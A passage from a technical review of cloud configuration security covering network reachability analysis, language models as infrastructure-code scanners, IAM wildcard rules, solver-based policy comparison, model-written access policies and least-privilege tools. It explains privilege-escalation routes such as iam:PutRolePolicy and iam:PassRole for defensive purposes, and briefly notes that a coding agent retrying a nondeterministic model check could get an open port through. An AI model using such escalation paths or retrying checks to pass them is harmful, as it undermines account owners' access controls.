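A scanner can check some of these conditions separately. For example, Checkov's CKV_AWS_88 flags virtual machines with a public address, and CKV_AWS_17 flags managed databases open to the public. But a machine that passes CKV_AWS_88 may still receive internet traffic through a load balancer. The routes are often in another team's repository. The listening program may not appear in the Terraform files if it comes with the machine's disk image.

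Amazon's researchers built a tool called Tiros to work out whether traffic can get through. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a small private network. It has two subnets, which are sections of the network with their own address ranges. The web subnet has two machines and a route to the internet, while the database subnet has one machine and only local routes. Each subnet also has a network ACL, a list of firewall rules for the whole subnet, which is unrelated to the bucket ACLs described earlier. The web subnet's ACL admits traffic to port 22 only from the 256 addresses that begin with 22.1.2.

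If all three machines had a security group that opened port 22 to everyone, CKV_AWS_24 would fail that group, even though SSH traffic from the internet could reach the web machines only from those 256 addresses and could not reach the database machine. The finding would greatly overstate the current exposure, but it would still be useful because a later change to the ACL or the routes would expose the machines.

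Tiros combines a snapshot of the network, a formal description of how AWS networking behaves, and a question into one logical formula. The snapshot includes the network's machines, subnets, routes and firewall rules. The description covers behavior such as the order in which AWS applies firewall rules, and one version of it has more than 240 rules. The question might be whether anyone on the public internet can reach a machine over SSH.

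In one version of the tool, the formula describes a graph. Each network component is a node, and each possible hop between components is an edge that may be open or closed, depending on the packet. For a machine whose network interface has the address 10.0.0.5, two of the conditions are:

```
source address ≠ 10.0.0.5       →  edge from interface to subnet is closed
destination address ≠ 10.0.0.5  →  edge from subnet to interface is closed
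```

For the SSH question, Tiros fixes the packet's protocol as TCP and its destination port as 22. A solver looks for values of the remaining fields that would let the packet reach a machine from the internet. As with Zelkova's analysis of bucket policies, if the solver finds none, it has ruled out every such packet. Tiros sends no traffic, so it can analyse networks that are too large to test by probing.

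Tiros can also follow indirect routes. One of its definitions lets an administrator "tunnel" from one machine to another directly or through a chain of other machines. A database machine with no public address might therefore be reachable through a web machine, and a rule about one security group cannot detect that route.

The analysis is fast enough for routine use. On 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018, the graph version took a median of 1.39 seconds and a maximum of 2.6 seconds. It could usually analyze artificial networks of 100,000 machines. But on one type of network with very many distinct paths, it took almost an hour for 10,000 machines. A version built on a different solver analyzed that network in 81 seconds.

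AWS customers use Tiros through Amazon Inspector, a security service that checked six reachability properties when the paper appeared. According to *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths*, VPC Reachability Analyzer uses the same model. The user names a source and a destination, such as an internet gateway and a virtual machine. AWS's *What is Reachability Analyzer?* explains that the service then returns either the hop-by-hop path or the component that blocks it.

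A file scan lacks both the snapshot, which has to include the parts of the network already in the account, and the model of how those parts interact. A team can supply both before deployment, but it takes work. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, with help from AWS, built a system on Tiros that proves properties of new network designs before anyone deploys them.

Even then, the analysis covers only what the network allows. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* notes that the service ignores the health of the machines behind a load balancer, so it can report a path to a machine where nothing is running. Someone also has to decide which paths are wrong, since the website in the example needs an open path to port 443.

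### Rules first, then a small model

A language model might judge from context whether a port should be open. It could flag an open port on a resource called `customer-db` but not one on a public website. Three studies from 2026 tested models on reading configuration, but none tested exactly this task.

The most cautious design keeps the rules and uses a model only to discard false positives. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) applies this design to GLITCH, a rule-based scanner for Ansible, Puppet and Chef. GLITCH flags anything that resembles a fault. In one script, it reported a hard-coded secret because a variable with "user" in its name had the harmless default value `ironic`.

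To train a filter, Mei and Fu had a large model, Claude Sonnet 4, label GLITCH's findings as right or wrong. They then trained a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, to imitate those labels. In use, GLITCH scans a script, the small model reads each flagged line, and the user sees only the findings that the model accepts. The test set had 241 scripts with 11,814 lines, in which human raters had marked 213 faults. Mei and Fu also asked large models to find the faults directly, with GLITCH's rules in the prompt. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

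| Method | Puppet | Ansible | Chef |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLITCH alone | 42%, 94% | 74%, 98% | 60%, 73% |
| IntelliSA | 85%, 85% | 95%, 82% | 88%, 68% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 72%, 78% | 83%, 91% | 67%, 63% |
| GPT-5 | 54%, 69% | 68%, 91% | 55%, 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50%, 62% | 51%, 75% | 46%, 61% |

Based on these percentages, GLITCH produced about 330 findings, of which 150 were false. IntelliSA cut the false ones to about 22 but also discarded 18 of the 180 real faults GLITCH had found. This is a good trade for a team that would otherwise ignore the scanner, but not if any of the 18 was a live password, and IntelliSA found only 51% of the hard-coded secrets. The precision figures also exclude scripts with no faults, which can trigger false alarms too.

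The nearest fault in the test set is a program set to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which makes it accept connections through all of the machine's network interfaces. Mei and Fu did not apply the filter to this fault because GLITCH's rule found all 14 cases without a false positive. That perfect score means less than it seems to, because the raters counted every such setting as a fault, whether or not the program was meant for the public. The filter could not have judged whether public access was intended, since it reads only the flagged line. It also can't recover faults that GLITCH misses.

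### Large models as scanners

Bin Bari (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, gave models the whole task. The test set had 56 Terraform repositories for AWS with 86 labelled faults. Each model worked first from instructions alone and then with similar examples, labelled secure or insecure, that a search tool had retrieved from other repositories. The false positives below follow from the thesis's precision figures:

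| Scanner or model | Faults found, of 86 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| tfsec | 79 | 81 |
| Checkov | 75 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructions alone | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with examples | 82 | 120 |
| GPT-5.1, instructions alone | 44 | 93 |
| GPT-5.1, with examples | 74 | 162 |

When given examples, Sonnet 4.6 found three more faults than tfsec and raised 39 more false alarms. These figures hardly support the thesis's conclusion that language models could replace rule-based tools. But the comparison may favour tfsec, as Bin Bari acknowledges, because the labels began as tfsec's own findings, which people then checked. If a model found a real fault that both tfsec and the checkers had missed, the finding would count as a false alarm.

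Sonnet 4.6 and tfsec tied on open inbound ports. The thesis defines that category by a single rule, AWS-0107, and Aqua's current description of the rule covers only SSH and RDP. The tie may therefore be weak evidence of how the two compare on databases that use other ports.

The models did better where context mattered. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 both flagged a hard-coded "test" label and a subnet that gave its machines public addresses, which every rule-based tool had missed. The thesis also credits models with deeper understanding for finding outbound rules open to `0.0.0.0/0`, but a rule can match that fixed text.

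The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 430 Ansible and Puppet scripts from GitHub, 341 of which had a fault. When the prompt asked only for a security analysis, GPT-4o found 42% of the faults and Gemini 51%. A second prompt told the models to identify the tool, list its typical faults and check the code and comments for each one. This raised GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 58% to 89%, and Gemini's from 66% to 74%.

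With the better prompt, GPT-4o detected all 13 scripts that had a program listening on `0.0.0.0`, up from 10, and Gemini detected 9, up from 6. But some results got worse, and Gemini's detection of unencrypted web connections in Ansible scripts fell from 59% to zero. Both models are old, and newer ones probably miss less, but a team that improves its prompt for one fault still has to test all the others again.

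### The cost of an unrepeatable verdict

Firouzi and colleagues note that a model's answers can vary when the prompt is identical. This matters most if the model can block a deployment. Suppose it overlooks an open database port in one run out of ten, independently each time. A developer who submits the unchanged file up to three times then has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of getting it through. A coding agent that retries automatically would have the same chance with each three attempts, without anyone intending to cheat. tfsec's seven misses in the Turku test are at least the same seven every time, so a team can write a rule for them.

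IntelliSA avoids much of this problem. Its small model runs locally, and a team can pin its version as it would a scanner's, so the same line should keep getting the same verdict. A large model is safer if it can only add comments to the scanner's report, not remove findings. Its false alarms then take time to read, but a wrong answer can't remove the scanner's warning about an open port 22.

None of the three studies told the models who each service was for. Bin Bari notes that the models had no company policies or repository-specific rules. This matters in an example from Firouzi and colleagues, where a user asked ChatGPT for a service on `0.0.0.0`, "accessible from anywhere". They count the setting as a fault, although the user had asked for public access. A model that reads the request along with the file could at least check whether the setting matches the request.

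However, an owner who writes down the intended access may not need a model to check it. If only the application should connect to the database, the Terraform file can name the application's security group, instead of an address range, as the permitted source for port 5432. A short custom rule can then reject any other source and give the same result on every run.

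## Wildcard permissions and what an access policy allows

An open port lets a stranger connect to a machine, and identity and access management (IAM) policies determine what a program on that machine can do in the cloud account. A common scanner rule looks for asterisks in these policies because asterisks are easy to find. The rule can miss a policy that gives its holder control of the whole account without using an asterisk, and it can flag a harmless policy that contains several.

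### How AWS decides on a request

The bucket policies described earlier are resource-based, meaning that the owner attaches them to a resource. Identity-based policies belong to a user, a group or a role, which is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily. In both kinds, each statement specifies an effect (`Allow` or `Deny`), the actions and resources it covers, and sometimes conditions. A resource-based policy also specifies principals, which an identity-based policy omits because it applies to the user, group or role it belongs to.

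Suppose that the following policy belongs to a role called `report-builder`, whose `team` tag is `marketing`:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/salaries/*",
      "Condition": {
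        "StringNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/team": "payroll" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

A program using this role can read `sales.csv`, because only the `Allow` statement matches. It cannot read `salaries/may.csv`, because both statements match that request and `Deny` overrides `Allow`, regardless of their order. It cannot delete `sales.csv` either, because no statement allows deletion and AWS denies any request that no statement allows. AWS (2025) calls this default an implicit deny, and a matching `Deny` statement an explicit deny.

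All three asterisks in this policy are reasonable. The two in the resources stand for files whose names the author cannot know in advance. The one in `s3:*` broadens the denial, which makes the policy stricter.

### What wildcard rules catch

Palo Alto Networks describes a rule that fails any policy with `"Action": "*"` in a statement, and rates the fault as high severity. Datadog has a narrower rule and rates it as medium. It fails a policy only if the action and the resource are both asterisks, which amounts to full administrator rights. Going by those descriptions, the two rules would treat four `Allow` statements as follows:

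| Action | Resource | Palo Alto Networks | Datadog |
|---|---|---|---|
| `*` | `*` | fail | fail |
| `*` | one bucket | fail | pass |
| `s3:*` | `*` | pass | pass |
| `iam:PutRolePolicy` | one role | pass | pass |

Missing the `s3:*` statement is serious because its holder can read or delete any file in the account's buckets. Action wildcards also seem common in practice. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined real serverless applications, which run as small functions on the provider's machines, and found at least one action wildcard in 184 of them (23.3%). The count includes wildcards limited to one service, such as S3. A rule could flag every action that contains an asterisk, but that would include `s3:Get*`, which covers only read actions.

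### Gaining power without a wildcard

The table's last statement contains no wildcard at all:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PutRolePolicy",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/report-builder"
}
```

An access policy that allows only one action on one resource can still lead to unrestricted access. For example, `iam:PutRolePolicy` allows its holder to write a policy into a role. If the `report-builder` role has this permission on itself, a program using the role can add a policy that allows every action on every resource. Security engineers call this privilege escalation.

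Several other actions have a similar effect. *IAM policies allow privilege escalation*, a page in the documentation of the cloud security scanner Prowler, explains that anyone with `iam:CreateAccessKey` for other users can create credentials for one of them and act as that user. Less directly, `iam:PassRole` lets its holder assign a role to an AWS service. A holder who can also start a virtual machine can give the machine a powerful role and run commands on it with that role's permissions.

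Scanners also have rules for privilege escalation. Palo Alto Networks lists actions that can cause it, including `iam:PutRolePolicy`, `iam:AttachUserPolicy` and `iam:AddUserToGroup`. A rule that looked for those names would catch the example, but the names alone don't show how much power the holder gains. Creating credentials for an administrator gives the holder far more power than creating them for a user who can only read one bucket, and the policies that distinguish those users may be in another file. A tool that manages staff accounts also needs some of these actions.

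### Comparing two policies

Another approach is to compare a policy with a second one that sets a standard for it. Once Zelkova has turned two policies into formulas, P and Q, a solver can search for a request that one policy allows and the other does not:

| "P and not Q" | "Q and not P" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no solution | no solution | P and Q are equivalent |
| solution | no solution | P is strictly more permissive |
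| no solution | solution | Q is strictly more permissive |
| solution | solution | each allows something the other forbids |

If "P and not Q" has no solution, P allows nothing that Q forbids. If "Q and not P" also has no solution, the two policies allow exactly the same requests, even if they are written differently.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, use this test and describe a mistake that it can find. Someone asks for developers to have read access to project files, meaning those under `project-data/`, and a language model writes the broader pattern `project-*`. In simplified form, P is the model's policy and Q the intended one:

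```
P:  principal = developers  and  action = getObject
    and  resource matches project-*

Q:  principal = developers  and  action = getObject
    and  resource matches project-data/*
```

The principal and action are the same in both policies, so any difference must come from the resource. A solution to "P and not Q" is a name that begins with `project-` but not with `project-data/`, such as `project-payroll/may.csv`, so P allows something that Q forbids. A solution to "Q and not P" would have to begin with `project-data/` but not with `project-`, which is impossible, so P is strictly more permissive. If P also denied access to `project-data/archive/`, both searches would succeed, and neither policy would be stricter.

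The solver's answer gives a reviewer a concrete request, which is easier to judge than a pattern. Backes and colleagues explain that in Zelkova, Q is an ordinary policy in the same language as P, so the person who sets the standard doesn't have to write logic.

### Checks before deployment

The public-access check described earlier is one of three that IAM Access Analyzer offers for use before deployment, all built on Zelkova:

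| Check | What the developer supplies with the policy | What the check looks for |
|---|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | an earlier version or a reference policy | any request that only the new policy allows |
| CheckAccessNotGranted | a list of actions, resources or both | access to anything on the list |
| CheckNoPublicAccess | the type of resource | public access |

AWS launched custom policy checks in November 2023 (AWS, *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning*, 2023). A separate basic validation checks a policy's grammar and whether it follows AWS's recommended practices.

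CheckNoNewAccess corresponds to "P and not Q", with the new policy as P. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, a PASS means the new policy allows no new access, while a FAIL means it might. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop virtual machines whose `Owner` tag matches their own username. The new version names the same actions but drops the condition. It fails the check because users could now stop one another's machines.

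A reference policy can also set an upper limit for policies that have no earlier version, which suits files a model has just written. This kind of reference policy typically allows a broad set of actions and denies the dangerous ones. AWS's example denies `iam:PassRole` for any role under `my-sensitive-roles/`, so a new policy that grants it is more permissive than the reference and fails the check. A team could deny `iam:PutRolePolicy` in the same way to catch the `report-builder` policy.

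CheckAccessNotGranted handles wildcards better than a text search. In the same AWS example, the list of forbidden actions includes `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, which deletes a database table, and a developer adds `dynamodb:Delete*` to a policy. The check fails the policy because the pattern covers the forbidden action, even though the action's exact name doesn't appear in the policy.

A policy can pass CheckNoNewAccess and still break an application by removing permissions it needs, because the check fails only policies that allow something new. Running the check again with the existing and new policies swapped would detect the removed permissions.

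The checks use only the policies they receive, so, as AWS notes, they cannot determine whether an account belongs to a particular organization. If an author replaces a condition that admits a whole organization with one that admits a single account in it, access shrinks, but the check cannot confirm this.

### Several policies, one decision

AWS evaluates every policy that applies to a request, and many of them may be missing from the file under review. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives the general rules for requests within one account. AWS combines the permissions from identity-based and resource-based policies, so an `Allow` in either is usually enough. Other policies set limits without granting access. A permissions boundary limits one user or role. Across an organization, a service control policy limits what the identities in its accounts can do, and a resource control policy limits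 access to the accounts' resources. A matching `Deny` in any of these policies overrides any `Allow`.

The limits have exceptions. For instance, if a bucket policy grants access directly to a user in the same account, the user's permissions boundary blocks that access only if the boundary explicitly denies it.

Organization-wide limits can make a wildcard less dangerous than it looks. If a role's policy allows every action but a service control policy allows only S3, the role can use only S3. The current risk is then lower than the scanner's finding suggests, as it is for an open port behind a stricter network ACL.

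Policies can also combine to allow a request that neither would allow alone. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a role called Ace in account 111, which asks to read a file from the bucket Photo in account 222:

| Case | Photo's bucket policy | Ace's identity policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | allows account 111 | none | denied |
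| B | none | allows reading from Photo | denied |
| C | allows account 111 | allows reading from Photo | allowed |

Access between accounts needs permission from both accounts. In case C, the bucket's owner trusts account 111, whose administrator delegates that access to Ace. The bucket policy names the account and not the role, so when Zelkova tests that policy with Ace as the principal, it finds no match, just as in case A. A tool that analysed each policy separately and required both to match would therefore wrongly report a denial.

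Amazon's tool for sets of policies, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, tests the bucket policy with both principals:

allowed = (identity policy allows Ace) and (bucket policy allows Ace or bucket policy allows account 111)

An explicit denial in either policy still overrides the result. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with AWS's real authorization code on about 1,500 generated cases, and the two agreed every time. The tests also exposed two edge cases missing from AWS's public documentation, which AWS has since changed. In a sample of a million requests, the tool answered 99% within 349 milliseconds, fast enough to run on every change.

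One team at Amazon uses the tool before changing service control policies, to confirm that the change won't allow forbidden access or cut off applications. When the paper appeared, the service was internal, and AWS was still building versions for customers. Even with such a tool, somebody has to collect the policies missing from the file.

### Policies rebuilt by language models

Researchers can also grade a model's work exactly by using a solver to compare policies. Vatsa and colleagues used 580 AWS policies, consisting of 41 from user forums and variations on them. For each one, a model wrote an explanation meant to be complete enough for someone else to rebuild the policy. In a fresh session, the same model wrote a new policy from the explanation alone, and a solver compared it with the original.

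Non-reasoning models produced an equivalent policy in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases. Most of the reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did so in 86.4% to 93.7% of cases, but one, a Claude model, did so in only 36.0%. Grok 3 had the highest rate but still changed what roughly one policy in sixteen allowed.

Comparing the explanations would not have revealed these errors, because the reasoning models' explanations of their rebuilt policies scored 90.7% to 96.0% for similarity to the original explanations. The models were also poor at applying the policies. Each model had to say which of 20 sample requests a policy would allow. The policy allowed half of them, so guessing would average 50%, and the reasoning models got 59.1% to 67.9% right. Their success at rebuilding policies may therefore come largely from copying exact names and patterns into the explanation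 and back out.

People who ask for a policy rarely supply so much detail. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, had newer models write policies from 375 sets of plain-language requirements. The models used Cedar, another authorization language in which a matching denial overrides any matching permission. 97.9% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and all of Claude Opus 5's were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% and 30.7%, respectively, passed every check of what they allowed. Both models passed more than 70% of the individual checks on average, so many of the failed policies were partly right.

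### The verification dilemma

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers describe a dilemma they call the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". Existing tools can turn a complete formal specification into a policy, which makes a language model largely unnecessary. A model is useful when someone writing a policy has only a request in ordinary language, but then there is often nothing exact to verify the model's policy against.

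A requirement from *RAISE* illustrates the trouble with ordinary language. Finance managers may make payments during business hours only, and "only for approved invoices unless the request comes from the corporate network". The exception could apply to the approval alone or to both restrictions:

```
Narrow:  manager and business hours and (approved or on network)

Wide:    (manager and business hours and approved)
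         or (manager and on network)
```

Zhou and colleagues treat the wide version as a mistake. The wording supports their reading, but a company could mean either version. A solver cannot decide which is meant, but it can find a request on which the two differ, such as a manager on the corporate network making a payment at midnight. The head of finance can say, without reading any policy code, whether that payment should go through. So a policy can be checked against a request written in ordinary language, provided that someone answers the questions the request raises.

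An incomplete specification can still be useful. A reference policy that forbids passing sensitive roles can be very short, and a team can check every policy that a model writes against it. A PASS rules out that one kind of harm but leaves the rest of the policy unchecked. Tests offer similar partial assurance. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a policy as correct if it compiles and passes style checks and automated tests, but does not treat such a policy as fully equivalent to what the owner wanted.

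*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that aims for a more complete specification. A model translates the requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer reads each one beside its source sentence and approves it. From these conditions, the system calculates floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and a solver reports any violations until the policy passes or the attempts run out.

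The researchers tested this on 200 cases with a known correct policy. AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 of them (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. Another 19 of its policies passed all their checks but were wrong, all because of mistakes in the floors or ceilings. In 17 of these, a floor required access that the correct policy denied, so the solver would have rejected the correct policy.

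AutoCedar's design also confirms part of the dilemma. The researchers acknowledge that joining the calculated floors gives a valid policy that passes every check, so nobody needs a model to write one at that stage. The model is more useful earlier, when it drafts the conditions, but there the reviewer, who can be a person or another model, is the only safeguard against a misunderstanding. The study did not evaluate the system with human reviewers. Its 200 test requirements were also more explicit than real documents usually are, which leaves fewer gaps for a reviewer to notice.

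## Least privilege and what the program needs

Whether a policy is too broad depends on what its holder has to do. A solver can show that one policy allows more than another, but it can't tell from the policies which permissions the holder needs. That depends on the application's code, which a configuration scanner does not read.

### Five functions with one policy

One application in *Permissions on the Loose* manages a list of tasks. Its five serverless functions work on a single table in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and share a policy that allows six actions on that table. Each function's code uses only one of them:

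| Function | Action it uses | Other actions it has |
|---|---|---|
| create | `PutItem` | 5 |
| list | `Scan` | 5 |
| get | `GetItem` | 5 |
| update | `UpdateItem` | 5 |
| delete | `DeleteItem` | 5 |

No function uses the sixth action, `Query`. If each action counts once for every function that has it, the policy makes 30 grants, and 25 of them (83.3%) are unneeded.

The policy names every action in full, so it passes a rule against action wildcards. But an attacker who takes over the list function, for instance through a malicious library, could use its excess permissions to delete every task, even though the function only displays tasks.

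Five of the 25 unneeded grants are for `Query`. The other 20 arise because the five functions share one policy, and each remaining action is needed by only one of them. A scanner could detect the shared policy, but it would have to analyze the code to determine which function needs which action.

Gill (2020), in *Least-Privilege Identity-Based Policies for Lambda Functions in Amazon Web Services (AWS)*, uses the definition of least privilege from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder: a program should have the smallest set of privileges that lets it do its job. As Gill points out, a policy can easily avoid excess privileges by denying everything, or avoid missing ones by allowing everything. Avoiding both errors requires knowing what the program does.

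### Working out the need from the code

*Permissions on the Loose* does this with a tool called PrivLess. The tool reads an application's configuration to find its functions, then follows each function into the other code it calls. It looks there for calls to AWS's software development kit (SDK), the library that programs normally use to access AWS services.

PrivLess then looks up the permissions for each call. The names often correspond, so `s3.getObject` usually needs `s3:GetObject`. But a call for a particular version of a file needs `s3:GetObjectVersion` instead, and a function whose call specifies an encryption key may also need access to KMS, Amazon's key management service. No cloud provider publishes a complete list of these rules, so Gill established the permissions for 171 AWS methods by experiment. PrivLess combines six kinds of evidence, including the SDK's files and AWS's reference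 pages, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

The next step corrects the result against the developer's policy, on the assumption that the application already works. PrivLess drops any permission that the policy doesn't grant, since a working application can't need it. It also restores permissions that it may have overlooked, if the function uses the same service, no other function visibly uses the permission, and restoring it would not let a read-only function write. What remains is a subtraction, shown here for the list function:

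```
granted:  Query, Scan, GetItem, PutItem, UpdateItem, DeleteItem
needed:   Scan
excess:   Query, GetItem, PutItem, UpdateItem, DeleteItem
```

The rule for restoring permissions, if applied literally, would return `Query` to the list and get functions, and PrivLess did restore it in a similar application. This would reduce the excess from 25 grants to 23. Even with all the code available, the number of permissions a program needs depends partly on such choices.

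### Excess permissions in 789 applications

The study covered 789 open-source applications on AWS with 1,293 functions and found excess permissions in 376 of the applications (47.7%). The real share may be higher, since the paper reports that only 26.1% had permissions close to their needs.

The paper's introduction gives an average of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 needed per application, while its results section gives 683.37 and 2.40. Wildcards raise both averages a lot, because a single asterisk can stand for thousands of actions. The medians, nine granted and one needed, describe a typical application better.

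Nearly all of the excess permissions are in applications with wildcards, but wildcard rules would miss most of the applications that have some excess. The two wildcard rules compared earlier would flag only the ten applications that allowed every action, seven of which did so on every resource. A rule against any asterisk in an action would flag 184. Of the 605 applications without an action wildcard, 44.1% had excess permissions. That is about 267 applications, or seven in ten of all those with excess.

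Most applications (699) gave all their functions one common policy. PrivLess could remove 74% of the permissions in these applications, compared with 41% in the 52 that had only separate policies for each function. Separate policies therefore help, but developers still include too many permissions in them.

Some of the unneeded permissions are dangerous because they allow privilege escalation. The study's abstract says 18.8% of applications had such unneeded permissions, but the results section gives that percentage beside a count of 93 applications, which is 11.8% of the 789. Another 19 applications did need permissions of this kind. Both percentages are rough because the study sorted permissions by keyword. For example, it counted any action that creates or updates a Lambda function (AWS's name for a serverless function) as a means of escalation.

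### How well the smaller policies worked

To check whether PrivLess had removed too many permissions, the study tested five applications with their original and reduced policies. One application failed to deploy, which left 31 functions. In LocalStack, which imitates AWS on a local machine, 29 functions behaved the same under both policies. On AWS itself, 21 did, and nine of the other ten never ran because of deployment problems. Only one function broke because of its reduced policy, after PrivLess missed a call that went through third-party code.

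These counts are somewhat high because they include six functions in each setting that failed in the same way under both policies. A function that fails before it reaches its cloud call provides no evidence about permissions. Excluding these failures leaves 23 functions that were shown to work with the reduced policy in LocalStack and 15 on AWS. The tests also checked mainly for missing permissions, so they don't show that every permission left in the reduced policies was necessary.

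The two main kinds of calls that PrivLess misses are those made through libraries that wrap the SDK, such as dynamoose, and those that a program sends directly to AWS over the web. In both cases, it can report a permission as excess when the program needs it.

Resource names are often harder to determine than actions. *ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) applied a similar analysis to 8,322 functions on three clouds and reports a complete answer, including the resources, for 94.8% of them, although its separate counts for each platform add up to 96%. The failures mostly involved calls that need a wildcard and names that are set only while a program runs, for example by a user. The percentage doesn't measure how often the answers were right.

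Shin and colleagues also describe access that does not appear in a function's own policy. If function A can read only one database but can call function B, which reads another, A can reach the second database through B. If A's code never calls B, comparing the policy with the code shows that the permission to call B is unneeded. If A does need to call B, the indirect access remains, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

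### IAM Policy Autopilot

A tool that can work out which permissions the code needs can also write the policy. Amazon launched one, IAM Policy Autopilot, at its re:Invent conference in 2025. It is free and open source, and coding assistants can call it. It does not use a language model, so the same code gives the same policy until AWS updates the tool's reference data.

Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, divide its work into three phases. Suppose a Python program uploads a file with this line:

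```
client.put_object(Bucket="b", Key="k", Body=data)
```

1. Extract: the tool finds the call and identifies the service. Both S3 and a media storage service have an operation called PutObject, but only the S3 version takes a `Bucket`, so this must be S3. Such clashes are common, and 1,257 of AWS's 14,283 operation names belong to more than one service.
2. Enrich: the tool looks up the actions that the operation may require and then any calls that S3 makes to other services on the program's behalf. If the bucket encrypts its files with KMS, S3 requests a key, and the program needs permission for that too. The tool repeats the search for each new call until it finds no more.
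3. Generate: the tool merges the permissions into a policy and can trace each one to a line of code or to a chain of calls between services.

The second phase finds a permission that the program needs but its code doesn't mention, because encryption is set on the bucket. It also adds permissions that the program may never use. For one encrypted upload, the resulting policy allows seven actions, including changing a file's tags, its ACL and the period when nobody may delete it.

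### Model-written policies compared with the need

Filieri and colleagues, who all work for AWS, tested the tool on ten small applications, each in four programming languages. For every application they also found a minimal policy, by removing actions until any further removal made the application fail. They then asked Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, to write policies for the same code. The prompt requested a policy that worked, not a minimal one. The researchers repeated each request five times, both with the application's code alone and with unrelated project files added:

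| Source of the policy | Worked, code alone | Worked, with unrelated files |
|---|---|---|
| IAM Policy Autopilot | 90% | not tested |
| Opus 4.6, no advice about resource names | 25% | 19% |
| Opus 4.6, told to use `*` for names it didn't know | 90% | 83% |
| Opus 4.6, told to use `*` for every resource | 90% | 88% |

The tool's policies granted enough permissions for nine of the ten applications in all four languages. The tenth used Amazon's data warehouse, Redshift, through a service that makes another call to get temporary credentials. Experts compile the tool's list of such dependencies by hand, and the list was missing that call. AWS has since added it.

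Too much access was not the model's main problem. On average, its policies contained about 1.45 times the minimum number of actions, compared with 2.2 to 4.4 times for the tool, depending on the programming language. Even the best selection of AWS managed policies, which are ready-made for common uses, allowed 51 times the minimum.

More often, the model's policies stopped the application from working. Some left out a necessary permission. One application needed a KMS key that its code did not mention, and the model included the permission in only one of 120 attempts. Other policies named resources too narrowly or contained unfilled placeholders, such as `${BucketName}`. The model also invented terms, including a condition, `redshift-data:DbName`, that does not exist in AWS. A scanner that checks only for excess permissions would pass a policy with any of these faults, and the developer would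 discover the problem when AWS refused a request.

The second test used a chatbot application with a wide range of AWS services. Filieri and colleagues replaced the policies of 12 of its handlers, the pieces of code that respond to particular events, with the tool's policies and ran each handler on AWS. The new policies were sufficient for 11. The remaining handler read a stored setting through a utility library, so the tool missed the call. PrivLess has the same weakness. The model identified the missing permission, but in four of five attempts it limited resource names to patterns that didn't match the real ones, so the handler still failed.

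For this larger application, the model told to use `*` for unknown names produced policies with 1.4 times as many actions as the tool's. Much of the excess came from service-level wildcards such as `bedrock-agentcore:*`, which covers 148 actions. Three handlers account for over 70% of the actions in the model's policies, and for six others the model's policy was smaller than the tool's. A rule against service-level wildcards could therefore flag the worst of these policies, but it would miss any excess actions listed by name.

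According to the abstract, the tool's policies grant about 60% fewer permissions than those of the chatbot's expert developers. But the paper's counts are 586 actions for the tool and 937 for the developers, a reduction of about 37%. Most of that difference comes from one handler, for which the tool's policy has 70 actions and the developers' has 339. Without that handler, the reduction is 14%. For two handlers, the tool's policy was more than twice as large as the developers' because it included permissions for shared code that those handlers never ran.

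### Wildcards in resource names

All of these figures cover only actions, not resources, so a policy can score well and still allow access to far too much data. *IAM Policy Autopilot*, AWS's launch post for the tool, shows a policy the tool generated for a program that uploads files to a single bucket. The policy allows `s3:PutObject` on `arn:aws:s3:::*/*`, which means any file in any bucket. The action is right, but the policy would also let the program overwrite files in unrelated buckets.

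Terraform files can supply the missing names. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) announced in May that the tool could match calls in the code with resources declared in Terraform and name the actual bucket in the policy. This doesn't help when the program gets a name only at run time.

Since August, the tool can also read a Terraform plan and write a policy that lets whoever applies the plan create, read, update and delete the planned resources, according to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026). The application itself should not have that policy. In one application that PrivLess examined, 517 of 570 grants came from `codedeploy:*`, a wildcard for a service that installs new versions of software. A deployment pipeline needs that access, but the application's 11 functions never used it.

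The same release added a warning for statements whose resource falls back to `*`. NewReleases' *github awslabs/iam-policy-autopilot 0.3.0* records that the developers removed the word "minimal" from the descriptions that coding assistants read because it was misleading. AWS's launch post had already said that the policies favor a working application over minimal permissions and that developers should refine them.

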